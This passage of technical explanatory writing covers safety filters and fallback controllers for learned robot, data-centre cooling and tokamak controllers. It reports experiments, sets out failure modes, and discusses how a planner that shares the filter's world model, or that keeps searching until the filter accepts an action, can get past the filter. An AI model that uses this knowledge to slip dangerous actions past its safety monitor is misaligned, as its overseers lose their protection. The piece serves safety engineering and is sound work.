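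The filter's first test used a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a task for which V could be calculated exactly. From 250 starting points where avoidance was possible, the filter's fallback policy avoided the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for a version that knew the car's true position and dynamics. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbors. The filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised success from 64% to 80%.

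Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data contained 1,000 recordings of random movement, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. They deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, which the demonstrator could safely lift from the wrong end. This policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one candy fell out. A good policy spilled one candy in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

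The same filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colors, but not from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The encoder may well have recognized them as bags of candy, while the world model predicted that they would move like the bag it was trained on. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict.

Seo and colleagues show how such a prediction goes wrong. Their world model's training data included no examples of a simulated car entering a certain forbidden zone. When they used the model to predict a drive into the zone, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

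Their filter therefore treats an uncertain prediction as a failure in its own right. If u is the ensemble's disagreement about a transition and ū a threshold set by conformal prediction, the margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ū − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The reachability calculation then steers away from states that lead to unfamiliar ones, as well as from those that lead to known failures. When even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot stops and waits for a person.

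The table gives results for 1,000 simulated runs in which an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The new filter prevented a third of the remaining failures but intervened five times as often. Another version, which did not separate unfamiliarity from ordinary randomness, had slightly fewer failures (18%) but left 28% of the runs unfinished.

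On a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the original filter, which they had given a stricter threshold to help it, and in 8% with the new one. Every replayed sequence was a known failure, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter interferes with good play.

Conformal calibration limits the false-alarm rate, which is how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions it misses.

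### Errors that the filter shares with the planner

Suppose the filter for the unstable system uses the model x⁺ = 1.1x + u. According to this model, the strongest correction works up to x = 10, so every state short of failure looks recoverable. The filter therefore allows a planner to take the system to 7. When the filter finally intervenes, the model predicts that the state will fall to 6.7, but it rises to 7.4, then 7.88, then 8.46. If the planner uses the same model, the same error makes its plan look both attractive and safe.

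A safety filter that uses the planner's own world model may protect much less than its average miss rate suggests. Say a planner proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 decisions and a filter misses 2% of dangerous actions. If these errors are unrelated, one dangerous action gets through in 50,000 decisions. But if the planner proposes dangerous actions mainly where the model wrongly predicts safety, a filter based on that model will miss most of them, and the rate stays close to one in 1,000. A planner that keeps searching until the filter accepts an action also selects for actions the filter wrongly accepts.

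Adding an ensemble helps only partly. The ensemble used by Seo and colleagues learns from the same recordings as the world model and takes the world model's latent states as input. It can't detect a difference that the encoder discards, and its members can all make the same error, as they did on the slippery floor.

An independent filter would need its own source of information, such as a separate set of recordings with many failures in them, a sensor the planner doesn't use (a force sensor in the wrist, for example), or a physical model with wide error bounds. For the unstable system, a filter that allows for any growth factor up to 1.25 would put the boundary at x = 4, which is safe for the true factor of 1.2. The engineer should test the fallback on the real system from the states where it would have to take over, and run it on separate hardware so that one crash can't disable both controllers.

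A safeguard that doesn't depend on the world model is usually less precise. A limit on the arm's acceleration, for example, doesn't account for which end of the bag the gripper is holding, so it would have to slow every lift to prevent the dangerous ones. The latent filter is probably the better choice when the risk is spilled candy, even though it shares the planner's errors. When the arm could hit a person, a crude limit that doesn't depend on the model is worth the lost speed.

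### Cooling plants

In 2016, Google began using machine learning to recommend cooling settings to its data center operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced a version that controlled the cooling directly. According to Cooling Post, it read thousands of sensors every five minutes, and the local control system verified each action before carrying it out. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* adds that a person could take over if an action seemed too risky.

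*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system in much more detail. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested it on a university campus and in a mixed-use building. Every five minutes, the system generated up to 100,000 candidate settings that satisfied 59 limits on its actions. An ensemble of networks predicted each candidate's energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. The system discarded a candidate if μ + ασ exceeded the limit for any of these quantities, where μ is the ensemble's average prediction, σ is the spread of its predictions, and α sets the degree of caution. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest pessimistic estimate of energy use, but occasionally explored.

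The building's own control system ran separate safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment. In a design close to Simplex, the older rule-based controller that had already run the building stayed in place as the fallback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the agent handing control back to that controller when no action was safe.

Before deployment, Luo and colleagues found that their networks had learned to ignore the actions and predict from the state alone, because the rule-based controller had nearly always chosen the same settings. The networks' average error was low, but they were useless for choosing an action. The researchers found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected, for example when one chiller runs instead of two at low load. They made a combined score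 on dozens of such tests the main criterion for deploying a new model, and accepted a higher average error in exchange for a better score.

Over three months at each site, with the two controllers mostly alternating by day, the system used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building. It stayed within the 24 limits about as often as the old controller. The trials were too short to test each safeguard separately, so it isn't clear which ones mattered. A cooling plant is also a relatively safe place to try this, because there are usually several minutes to notice warm water from a bad setting before anyone is affected.

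### A tokamak

A tokamak's controller has far less time. The machine uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma in a ring-shaped vessel, and an elongated plasma is unstable without constant correction. In 2022, Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported in *Nature* that a neural network had controlled the plasma in a tokamak. The network read magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times per second. It learned entirely in a simulator and ran on the real machine without further training.

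The researchers knew that their simulator represented plasma badly in some regimes. During training, they ended an episode with a poor reward whenever the simulated plasma entered one of these regimes or broke an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, so the network learned to avoid both. This resembles the HALT state in MOReL, except that physicists chose the regimes from what they knew about the simulator, whereas MOReL relies on disagreement between models. The researchers also varied the plasma's resistivity and other uncertain properties within ranges seen in earlier experiments.

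In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and held its position and current, then handed over to the network at a preset time. Simplex switches in the opposite direction, to the conventional controller, when it detects a problem. Operators could serve as the fallback in Google's data centers, but a person could not have done so here because actions were only a tenth of a millisecond apart.
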